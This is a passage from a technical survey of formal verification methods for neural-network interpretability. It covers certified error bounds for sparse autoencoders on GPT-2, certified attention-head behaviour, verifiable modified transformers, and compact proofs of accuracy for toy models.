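Méloux and colleagues tested agreement on data, so a proof over a continuous region with a small tolerance might reject many of these circuits, but it could not always reduce them to one. In the XOR network with six components, {v1} matches the network exactly on every possible input, and so do the four circuits that pair v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. All five are subset-minimal, and {v1} shares no components with the other four. Testing more inputs or tightening the tolerance would not rule out any of them.

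One could choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra component is a good reason to dismiss another explanation. They also consider the pragmatic answer that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the related point that proofs certify a circuit without identifying a unique true one.

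Large models show the same ambiguity. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the IOI task, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96, yet both scored the right name above the wrong one every time. This test is looser than a bound on the output, because it checks only which name scores higher.

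Researchers disagree about whether such differences matter. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models, varying only word frequency in the prompts. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections specific to one set of prompts also helped on the others. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a class of interchangeable circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the search method, the patching and the scoring on GPT-2 Small. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The most common result attributed the task to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

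These findings are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, while Mahale varied it. In Mahale's study, the combination of patching method and replacement data accounted for 79 percent of the variation in circuit size. Many of the circuits therefore describe how the network behaves under different interventions.

Verification can settle part of this dispute. If two circuits are each proved to stay within δ of the network's outputs across the same domain, under the same measure, then their outputs differ by at most 2δ on that domain, no matter how few components they share.

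A circuit can match the network's output even when components outside the circuit affect that output. In the XOR network, the certificate for {v1} covers the circuit with all five of the other components set to zero. It does not guarantee that the output will stay the same if only one of them is removed. Deleting v2 alone, for example, would change the network's output from x2 to x1 ⊕ x2, because nothing would cancel v3.

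## How far do proofs about internal mechanisms reach in language models?

Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in image networks with at most 72 components. Language models are far larger and contain operations that verifiers handle badly. Even so, three studies from 2026 prove properties of the internals of GPT-2-sized models. GPT-2, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. One study bounds the error of a readable replacement for a single layer, another certifies which positions individual attention heads attend to, and the third verifies a circuit in a model that the study's author had altered.

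### Attention heads and replacement networks

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 blocks. Each block adds two updates to the vector, first from an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and then from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

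Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads. For each token, a head gives a score to that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head copies a weighted average of information from those tokens into the current token's position. The weights are easy to read because they show which token the head attends to most.

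MLPs are harder to read because, on the usual view, many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a replacement network, a sparse and more readable network that stands in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder takes a residual stream vector h and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

A transcoder has the same form, but its output should match MLP(h) instead of h. The middle layer is wide, with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, and training keeps most of them at zero on any token. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it. These labels describe the replacement network, so they explain the original model only as far as the replacement matches it.

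### How closely does a replacement network match its layer?

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the disagreement. They call a sparse autoencoder δ-equivalent to its layer on a domain B if

|h_i − SAE(h)_i| ≤ δ for every h in B and every entry i.

For a transcoder, the difference is between MLP(h) and the transcoder's output. The aim is to certify the smallest possible δ.

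The domain is a box of activations around one sentence. To build it, Ladner and Althoff ran rewordings of the sentence through the model and recorded the residual stream vector at one chosen token. For each entry of the vector, the box covers the range from the lowest recorded value to the highest. The rewordings are meant to keep the sentence's meaning, so a replacement network that explains a robust model should show much the same features for all of them. In tests on five families of language models, rewording often changed many of the most active features.

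As in the circuit proofs, the verifier treats the two networks as one larger network and bounds the difference between their outputs. The obstacle is the width of the middle layer, which the verifier avoids handling directly:

1. It computes the exact range of each feature's input over the box.
2. It replaces each feature's ReLU with a straight line plus an error interval wide enough to cover the difference on that range.
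3. The encoder, the straight lines and the decoder are now all linear, so it multiplies them into a single matrix of 768 by 768 numbers.
4. It subtracts this matrix from the corresponding one for the model's own layer and bounds what remains.

For GPT-2, this method takes about 1/32 of the computation a direct method would need. Analyzing a typical sentence at a typical layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Because the method treats one layer at a time, the size of the whole model matters little, and Ladner and Althoff applied it to models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

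The verifier is sound but incomplete, so its upper bound on the error may be loose. An attack that searches the box for large errors gives a lower bound, and the true maximum lies between the two.

#### What the bounds show

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified error was below 1. Rewording the sentence changed the model's own residual stream by similar amounts, so the low error offers only limited reassurance. The errors grew in later layers. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation rather than just copy their input.

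The errors the attack found also grew with depth, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the growth. Part of it could come from larger activations in later layers, because δ is an absolute error rather than a percentage.

For Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion parameters), the bounds at layer 1 were fairly tight. With light rewording, the attack found a median error of 0.055 and the verifier certified 0.225. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the attack found 0.19 and the verifier certified 1.9. This autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features. On the larger boxes, for almost all of the 131,072 features, the verifier could not determine whether the feature would be one of those 32.

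#### Training for smaller bounds

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6. During training, they computed the set of errors possible over a box and penalised the size of that set. This verification-aware training cut the median certified error by about 90 percent. It also made the autoencoder sparser, with 14 active features on a typical token instead of 74.

The bound on the remaining error was still about 50, for boxes whose widest entry typically varied by 0.69 in either direction. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound was above 870. A bound of 50 on every entry is too loose to prove that the autoencoder tracks changes as small as those inside the box.

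A separate experiment let all 768 entries vary by the same radius and retrained the autoencoder to match each radius. The table gives the median certified errors at layer 6.

| Radius for every entry | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the bound worse on the smallest boxes, because the retrained autoencoder reproduces the original sentence less accurately and that error remains however small the box is. But its error grows more slowly as the box expands.

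#### Do the same features stay active?

The same calculation can prove that a feature stays among the 20 strongest everywhere in the box. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value there. For example, a feature that ranges from 3 to 5 passes if fewer than 20 others can reach 3. Only two or three of the original top 20 features passed, even after retraining.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the lightest rewordings. This is plausible, but the test is also strict because it uses the highest value of each rival separately, even though there may be no single activation that produces them all. The box is also very permissive, since 5,569 features of the retrained autoencoder can become active somewhere inside it, compared with 14 on the original sentence.

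An explanation can be stable and still unfaithful, so stable features would not be enough. Ladner and Althoff point out that a small reconstruction error is not enough either, because a dictionary with too few features may have none for the concept an auditor is looking for.

#### Why the layers do not chain

Each certificate covers one layer and applies to a box of activations built from a sample of rewordings. Researchers could measure the error on the sampled rewordings directly, without a proof. The certificate also covers nearby activations in the box, but a new rewording may produce activations outside it.

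A proof for the whole model would need to start from a set of inputs and follow it through every block. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then checking that all its possible outputs fall inside the next block's box. If they do, the individual proofs combine into one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would make the bound much looser. In the table above, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied the bound by about 190, even with retraining. Under the proposal, developers could also retrain the model's own blocks to shrink their outputs, but the proof would then describe a different model.

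### Where does an attention head look?

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a model's attention heads without changing the model. A typical statement is that a head, when processing a certain token, always attends most to a particular earlier token. Researchers often infer a head's role from observing such a pattern on individual inputs. The proof shows that the pattern holds for every input in a small region.

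The region contains all changes of up to ε in each entry of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input. For most of the GPT-2 results, ε is 0.001. In BERT-tiny, a small text model that Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate the radius, the two closest tokens in the vocabulary differ by 0.03 in at least one entry. A region this small therefore contains no other sentence. The certificate covers slight numerical changes to one sentence's embeddings, whereas the boxes of Ladner and Althoff contain the activations of several sentences.

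#### Using the fact that attention adds up to 1

A verifier that bounds each attention weight separately ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. The set of non-negative weights with this property is called a simplex. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose weights have these bounds:

s1 in [0.5, 0.7], s2 in [0.3, 0.5], s3 in [0.2, 0.4].

To prove that the first token gets the most attention, the verifier has to show that s2 − s1 is always negative. If it bounds each weight separately, s2 and s1 can both be 0.5, so the difference can be 0 and the proof fails. But attention weights must add up to 1, and those values would bring the total to at least 1.2. The three lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The difference is therefore −0.2, which proves the claim.

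In general, the verifier starts with every attention weight at its lower limit and distributes the remaining attention in the way worst for the claim. This method is fast and gives exact answers for the permitted weights. It tightens bounds on the total attention a group of tokens receives and on how spread out the attention is.

For the question of which token comes first, Zhang and colleagues use a more direct method. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the verifier can compare the scores and skip the weights. Each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, and many verifiers lose accuracy by bounding the vectors separately. This method keeps the difference between two scores as a polynomial. Suppose a rival's score minus the leader's is

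−0.5 + 0.2·a − 0.1·b + 0.1·a·b,

where a and b describe the disturbance and range from −1 to 1. Adding up the largest possible value of each term gives −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1. The rival can never catch up.

#### Certified and tested rates

The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues could certify that the most-attended token stays the same. The last column shows how often it stayed the same under an attack that searched for a counterexample. The true rate is at most that figure and, if the certificates are valid, at least the certified rate.

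| Model and layer | Radius ε | Inputs | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first layer | 0.001 | 5 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, second layer | 0.001 | 5 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, third layer | 0.001 | 1 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 3 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Each input provides about a hundred combinations of head and token position, or more in the larger model, but the combinations from one sentence are not independent. The two rates are nearly equal at the first layer, so the method leaves little undecided there, but they differ by 30 percentage points at the next layer. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per input, and doubling the radius to 0.001 reduced the certified rate to 13.5 percent.

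#### A sampled term in the deeper certificates

The results for the second layer and beyond are not complete proofs, because they rely on an error bound estimated from samples. To reach a deeper layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate everything before it by a linear function around the original input. The bound on the approximation's error depends on how much the true function's slopes change across the region. No tight formula is available for this change, so they measure the slopes at 30 sampled points, take the largest change, and enlarge it by a safety factor.

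A sample can miss the worst point, as happened in related checks where Zhang and colleagues tried to certify GPT-2's next-token prediction with a safety factor of 1.5. An attack changed the prediction in two of the certified cases. They raised the factor to 2 and found no contradictions in 450 checks of model outputs. This is good testing practice, but choosing a factor that removes the known failures doesn't prove there are no others.

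The error also has a rigorous bound, which Zhang and colleagues argue supports the sampled error. In a small four-layer transformer, the sampled error was never more than 1.33 percent of the rigorous bound. This shows that the rigorous bound is far larger, but not that the sampled error is above the true error, which a sound certificate requires. Using the rigorous bound would restore soundness but make the error term much larger.

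Some of the first-layer figures are also hard to reconcile with a sound method. For the claim that the most-attended token keeps at least a fifth of the attention, the certified rate on GPT-2 was 95.4 percent, but only 89.0 percent of cases survived the attack. At a radius of 0.005, the rates were 85.4 and 44.8 percent. A sound verifier cannot certify a claim that an attack has refuted, so either some certificates are wrong or the two rates measure different things. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the attack, which would make the certificates false. The rates in the table above do not have this problem, although a similar reversal appears in the last layer of the four-layer transformer.

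#### Two heads with the same role

Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, on 60 prompts that repeat a name. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labelled both as duplicate-token heads, meaning that they attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. At a radius of 0.0005, head 0.10 had a certified attention target on all 60 prompts and head 0.1 on only one. At a radius of 0.001, the counts were 57 and zero.

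Ordinary inspection had already separated the two heads, although Zhang and colleagues describe this difference as invisible to inspection of single inputs. Head 0.10 behaved as labelled on all 60 undisturbed prompts, and head 0.1 did so on 36. The missing certificate doesn't prove that head 0.1 changes its target, and the comparison includes no attack rates that would confirm it, so the result is better evidence that head 0.10 is reliable than that head 0.1 is unreliable.

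An attention head can be stable without being important. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters, on a task that required finding a marked token, the head with the more stable attention contributed almost nothing. The other head shifted its attention as the input changed, as the task required. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 percent after removing the more stable head, compared with 78.5 percent after removing the head selected using gradients.

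### Changing the model to make it checkable

Many of the difficulties above come from the transformer's operations. Softmax uses exponentials, attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and LayerNorm divides each vector by its standard deviation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removes these operations from the part of the model that the proof covers.

Somani started with a model of GPT-2's size trained with two substitutions. Sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and sets many attention weights to exactly zero, replaced softmax. In the MLPs, LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, replaced a smooth activation function. Somani then removed LayerNorm through further training, which left fixed scaling factors in its place. Together, the changes raised the model's loss on web text modestly, from 3.13 to 3.21.

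#### The search for an existing circuit

Somani first looked for circuits that the altered model already contained. The tasks included closing a quotation with the matching mark, single or double, and closing a bracket with the matching type. After selecting circuits on 768 prompts, Somani tested them on 512 new ones. The quote circuit had 17 connections and made one mistake. The bracket circuit made none, but it had 340 connections and used all 144 attention heads in the model.

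The tasks are almost the same, since both require finding an opening symbol and copying its type. The difference in circuit size therefore reflects how training distributed the computation more than how hard the tasks are. It also suggests that some simple behaviours may not have a small exact circuit.

#### Building a circuit instead

For the quote task, Somani replaced two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0, with short programs. Each program selects which tokens to read from by fixed rules about their identity and position, so it doesn't need to multiply input-dependent vectors together. The model then needed some retraining to work with the programs.

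Retraining the whole model restored the right answers, but the model could still produce them after both programs were removed. Somani therefore trained only the weights that carry information through the programs and froze all other parameters. Deleting the programs also deletes everything this training changed, so the training cannot have created a new route around them.

The final circuit has three connections. It runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the program in place of head 7.11, and then to the output. Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary. The domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark, and the proof establishes four properties:

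- The circuit prefers the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changing content that should not matter to the task does not change the answer.
- Removing any one of the three connections makes the answer wrong on 640 prompts.
- The answer stays the same if every entry of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

Fixing a prompt also fixes the programs' choices and the sign of each LeakyReLU input, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. The method is therefore complete for these claims, meaning that it leaves no case undecided. It checked everything in 67 seconds.

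Checking the first three properties amounts to exhaustively testing a finite list, as Somani acknowledges for the comparison of answers. Only the last property covers infinitely many cases. Because the output step is linear, its safe radius has an exact formula. If the right mark scores m higher than the other, and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to w, the answer is safe for changes smaller than m/w. The smallest radius on the list was 0.015. But these changes are made after the circuit has run, so the result doesn't cover altered prompts. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the list, a synthetic input of at most three tokens.

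A solver can find disagreements that testing misses. In a related experiment, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate another quotation circuit and proposed a program to explain it. The program matched the network on every example used to select it, but the solver then found that the two disagreed on an exclamation mark followed by a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

### Does a checkable model explain the original?

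Somani tested the model without heads 7.11 and 9.0, before any programs were installed, and it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98 percent). The model therefore had another way to do the task on those prompts. It already lacked softmax and LayerNorm, so it was not OpenAI's GPT-2, but it was the network that the circuit search had tried to explain.

The verified circuit is therefore sufficient for the task, but it is not the only mechanism that performs it. Removing one of its connections breaks the isolated circuit, but deleting both programs from the full model leaves the same 1,256 answers correct. Somani states these limits and does not claim that the original attention heads implement the programs.

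The original model may not matter to someone who plans to use the altered one, since the explanation describes the network they will be using. They would still need to know how much the alteration worsens performance. Installing and calibrating the programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 24.7 to 25.6. That is a small loss for one verified task, but the verification guarantees nothing about the model's other behaviour.

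A more ambitious option is to train the whole model to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quotations. An early MLP produces one signal for the presence of an opening mark and another for its type, and a later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second. The evidence for these circuits comes from patching, not proof, but they are small enough to be natural candidates for a verifier. However, the OpenAI researchers consider such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

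Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, go further and verify programs instead of a neural network. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language designed to capture what transformers can compute. A program for balanced brackets needs four rules, which count the opening and closing brackets, check that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and check that the totals match at the end. An automatic checker can prove that two such programs accept exactly the same strings of any length, a much larger domain than a list of prompts. But the programs are learned from examples, not from a trained transformer, so the proof covers only the program.

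Simplified models can still provide good hypotheses about ordinary ones. In the weight-sparse model, a circuit for nested lists averages a signal over all the preceding text, which suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, and the same inputs also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability. The verified quotation circuit has the same broad structure as the one in the weight-sparse model. These similarities suggest that different models may learn related mechanisms, but they don't prove it for any particular model.

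A proof that connects the two models would have to bound the difference between them, as Ladner and Althoff do for single layers. OpenAI's researchers have begun to train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, but their results are preliminary and include no certified bound. Suppose someone proved that each quotation mark's score differs by at most δ between an original model and its checkable version. Wherever the right mark's score led by more than 2δ in the checkable version, the original would give the same answer. It could still reach that answer through different internal steps, so a proof about the mechanism would also have to compare those steps.

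## Can understanding a network shorten proofs about its overall performance?

The proofs in the last two sections compare an explanation with part of a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the whole network's accuracy. They call this a compact proof because it should take far less computation than running the network on every input. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy, so the proof's length and the bound's tightness can be used together to judge the explanation.

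### How an interpretation becomes a proof

A compact proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The other is a general argument, worked out on paper, that for any network of a given design, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the time researchers spend studying the network. They leave the effect of rounding errors to future work.

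Some proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0 percent takes no computation, and running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains that running only some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong gives a result between these extremes. If the network is always right, running half the inputs takes half the computation and proves an accuracy of at least 50 percent. An interpretation is useful only if it makes it possible to prove a higher accuracy with the same computation, or the same accuracy with less.

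The program also has to handle the parts the interpretation leaves out. Pessimal ablation gives those parts the values that would hurt performance most, rather than the zeros or mean values used in ordinary patching, because a lower bound has to hold even in the worst case.

The small network from earlier sections shows the difference. On the unit square, its output is y = h1 − h2, where h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 lies between 0 and 1. It predicts "positive" when y ≥ 0.5, which holds on 71.9 percent of the square. Suppose someone interprets the network as "h1 alone" and wants a lower bound on that percentage.

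| Value assumed for h2 | Share of the square predicted positive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% |
| its mean, 1/6 | 77.8% |
| its worst value, 1 | 12.5% |
| 0 where x2 ≥ x1, and 1 elsewhere | 50% |

The first two figures are above the true share, so they are not lower bounds. The third is a valid but loose bound. The last row also uses the fact that h2 is zero wherever x2 ≥ x1, which raises the proved share from 12.5 to 50 percent.

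### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task they call Max-of-4. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Only about 16.8 million input sequences are possible, so all of them can be checked. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

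All the models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 larger gets roughly 480 times as much. The head then copies the number it attends to into the output, and does so reliably except for the smallest numbers (up to about 6). A direct path also carries the last number in the sequence to the output, but this path and the order of the numbers both have little effect.

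The table shows how much accuracy different proofs could establish, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean-plus-difference trick | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
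| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.610 | 2^13 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and direct path | 2^21 | 0.283 | 2^13 |

#### Why three numbers are enough

The cubic proof checks only sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. A convexity argument extends the result to all other sequences.

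Each number in the sequence pushes the output towards or away from a given wrong answer, by an amount equal to the number's attention weight multiplied by the effect of copying it. The network avoids that answer if these contributions add up to less than zero. Softmax divides all the weights by the same positive total, which cannot change the sign of the sum, so the proof can ignore that division. Once the largest and last numbers are fixed, the contribution of each remaining number doesn't depend on the others, so the worst case fills all the remaining places with whichever number contributes most towards the wrong answer.

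For example, the sequence (10, 20, 30, 15), with invented contributions of 25, 150, −2,000 and 60, has a total of −1,765. Replacing the 10 with a second 20 gives −1,640, and replacing the 20 with a second 10 gives −1,890. If the network is right on both altered sequences, it must be right on the original, because the original total lies between theirs. The full proof also covers the small effects of order by assuming the worst arrangement.

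The drawback is that when a simple sequence fails, the proof cannot certify any sequence that depends on it. A bound of 0.9531 leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, although an average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The bound covers every possible sequence rather than small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, but like any bound on an average, it does not identify which sequences the model gets wrong.

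The saving is greater for longer sequences. When the network's task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

#### The mean-plus-difference trick

A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it considers two at a time. It groups all numbers well below the largest, assumes that copying any of them does as much harm as copying the worst one, and counts the network as wrong on every sequence whose second-largest number is close to the largest.

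Working with pairs creates another problem. Suppose the network's margin of safety is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the proof can examine f and g only separately. The simple method adds the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but those minima may occur at different values of y, and y can't have both values at once.

Suppose f = 10y and g = 10 − 10y ± 1, where y is 0 or 1 and the sign depends on z. The true minimum of f + g is 9, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 and −1, for a bound of −1. The mean-plus-difference trick averages g over z, which gives 10 − 10y, and moves that average from g to f. The new f is always 10 and the rest of g is ±1, so the bound becomes 10 − 1 = 9.

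This trick doubled the proved accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 without noticeably increasing the computation. It works well here because, as the interpretation had already shown, some of the model's components barely vary along one of their inputs.

#### Low-rank versions

The low-rank proofs use the interpretation in more detail. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Almost every row shows the same rising pattern, so a single row describes the table well. A table whose rows are all multiples of one row is a rank-one matrix. The strongest rank-one pattern in these scores is about 620 times as large as the next. A proof can use this pattern and bound the remainder with little computation.

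At this size, the low-rank proofs take about as many operations as the sub-cubic proof and establish less. As models get larger, the number of operations for the attention and direct-path calculations grows more slowly in the low-rank proofs, but the copying step keeps their total growing at the same rate as the sub-cubic proof's. Gross and colleagues could not bound that step without multiplying out its matrices, and they attribute this partly to not understanding how the model does the copying.

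### Does better understanding give better bounds?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof contains by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the free numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the structure the proof relies on is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2^14 numbers, roughly the number of entries in the matrices that describe attention, copying and the direct path.

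Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. Part of this correlation is automatic, because anything left unexplained has to be checked by computation. A more independent test keeps the type of proof fixed and compares models. The closer a model's attention scores are to rank one, the more faithful the rank-one interpretation is, and the tighter the bound should be.

The 151 models showed this pattern, but the relationship was modest. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds (R²). In models for longer sequences or larger vocabularies, the figure ranged from 22 to 42 percent. Closeness to rank one is also a narrow measure of faithfulness, because it describes one matrix in models that all use the same mechanism.

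The trend reverses across different types of proof, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding are also shorter, and shortening a proof discards information. A bound of 0.70 from a short proof can therefore reflect more understanding than a bound of 0.95 from a longer one.

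### Rival explanations of the same network

Two teams mentioned in the first section published contradictory mechanisms for the same model. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to examine that dispute. Each network is given two ways of shuffling five objects and learns to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

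Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents shuffles as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron sorts the shuffles into subsets called cosets and treats all members of a coset alike. Wu and colleagues later found a structure that accounts for both observations. The neurons track how a shuffle rearranges a small set of points, typically five spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions. Together, the neurons cover every pair of points.

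If this description were exact, the network would be perfectly symmetric. Its scores for one pair of shuffles would be the same as for any other pair, with the answers relabelled, and the right answer would always get the same score. A single run would then settle all 14,400 cases. The real network is only approximately symmetric, so the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly.
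2. Calculate the idealised network's lead, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score.
3. Bound how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

A false interpretation cannot produce a false bound, because step 3 measures the disagreement. It only makes the bound looser.

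Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Checking all the inputs took 2.2 seconds per network and confirmed 100 percent accuracy. The coset interpretation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 percent for every network. The new interpretation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4 percent. It proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half.

The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the description, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7 percent, so the 45 exceptions contributed almost nothing to the overall average. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so those descriptions were accurate but did not explain how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

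### Neurons that add up areas

The Max-of-4 models have no MLP, which is often the hardest part of a transformer to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, starting again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents numbers as angles and that the MLP doubles an angle, but they had checked this by running the MLP on every input.

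Yip and colleagues explain how the doubling works. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The angle φ differs from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. A network with infinitely many evenly spread neurons could compute the integral exactly, so the remaining question is how much error comes from using a few hundred rectangles.

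The relevant curve never rises or falls by more than 2 per unit of angle. This limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle, and adding these limits over all the neurons bounds the total error for every input. The calculation takes one pass through the neurons, regardless of how many inputs there are. For the four frequencies in the main model, the proven upper bound on the error was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent.

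In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, every neuron used matching input and output frequencies. Among those that also had small measured errors, the median bound was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound. Any bound below 100 percent is informative, but these bounds apply to only one step of the network and do not prove that it adds correctly.

The bounds are loose because they assume all the errors are in the same direction. But a stretch of the curve with too many rectangles often lies next to one with too few, and the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate this cancellation with little compute.

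### Small errors that compound

The same problem is worse when errors pass through several matrices in a row. In the Max-of-4 models, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Multiplying them out and then separating the main pattern leaves a small remainder. Separating the main pattern from each matrix first takes less computation in large models, but it leaves several remainders, and the proof must allow for them combining in the worst possible way.

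With an internal width of 32, each score is the sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products. As a rough estimate, if every product were +1 or −1 at random, the sum would typically be about 181 in size. In the worst case, where all the products have the same sign, its size would be 32,768, or 181 times larger.

Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless error" and consider it the main obstacle to compact proofs. When they approximated the attention matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. More careful methods gave the bounds of 0.316 and 0.283 at the bottom of the table.

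The remainders have almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Gross told Filan that replacing the attention scores with their rank-one part probably improves performance slightly. But proving that the noise is harmless requires ruling out every way it could add up. In a small model, researchers can check this by multiplying out the matrices. Gross pointed out that with nonlinear functions between the matrices, the proof would have to cover all their possible interactions, which can take as much computation as running every input.

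Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, according to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

### An attempt on language models

For the toy models, researchers had to design each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process for language models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers at once. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if the reconstruction were perfect. It then bounds how far the real activations could be from the reconstructed ones, layer by layer:

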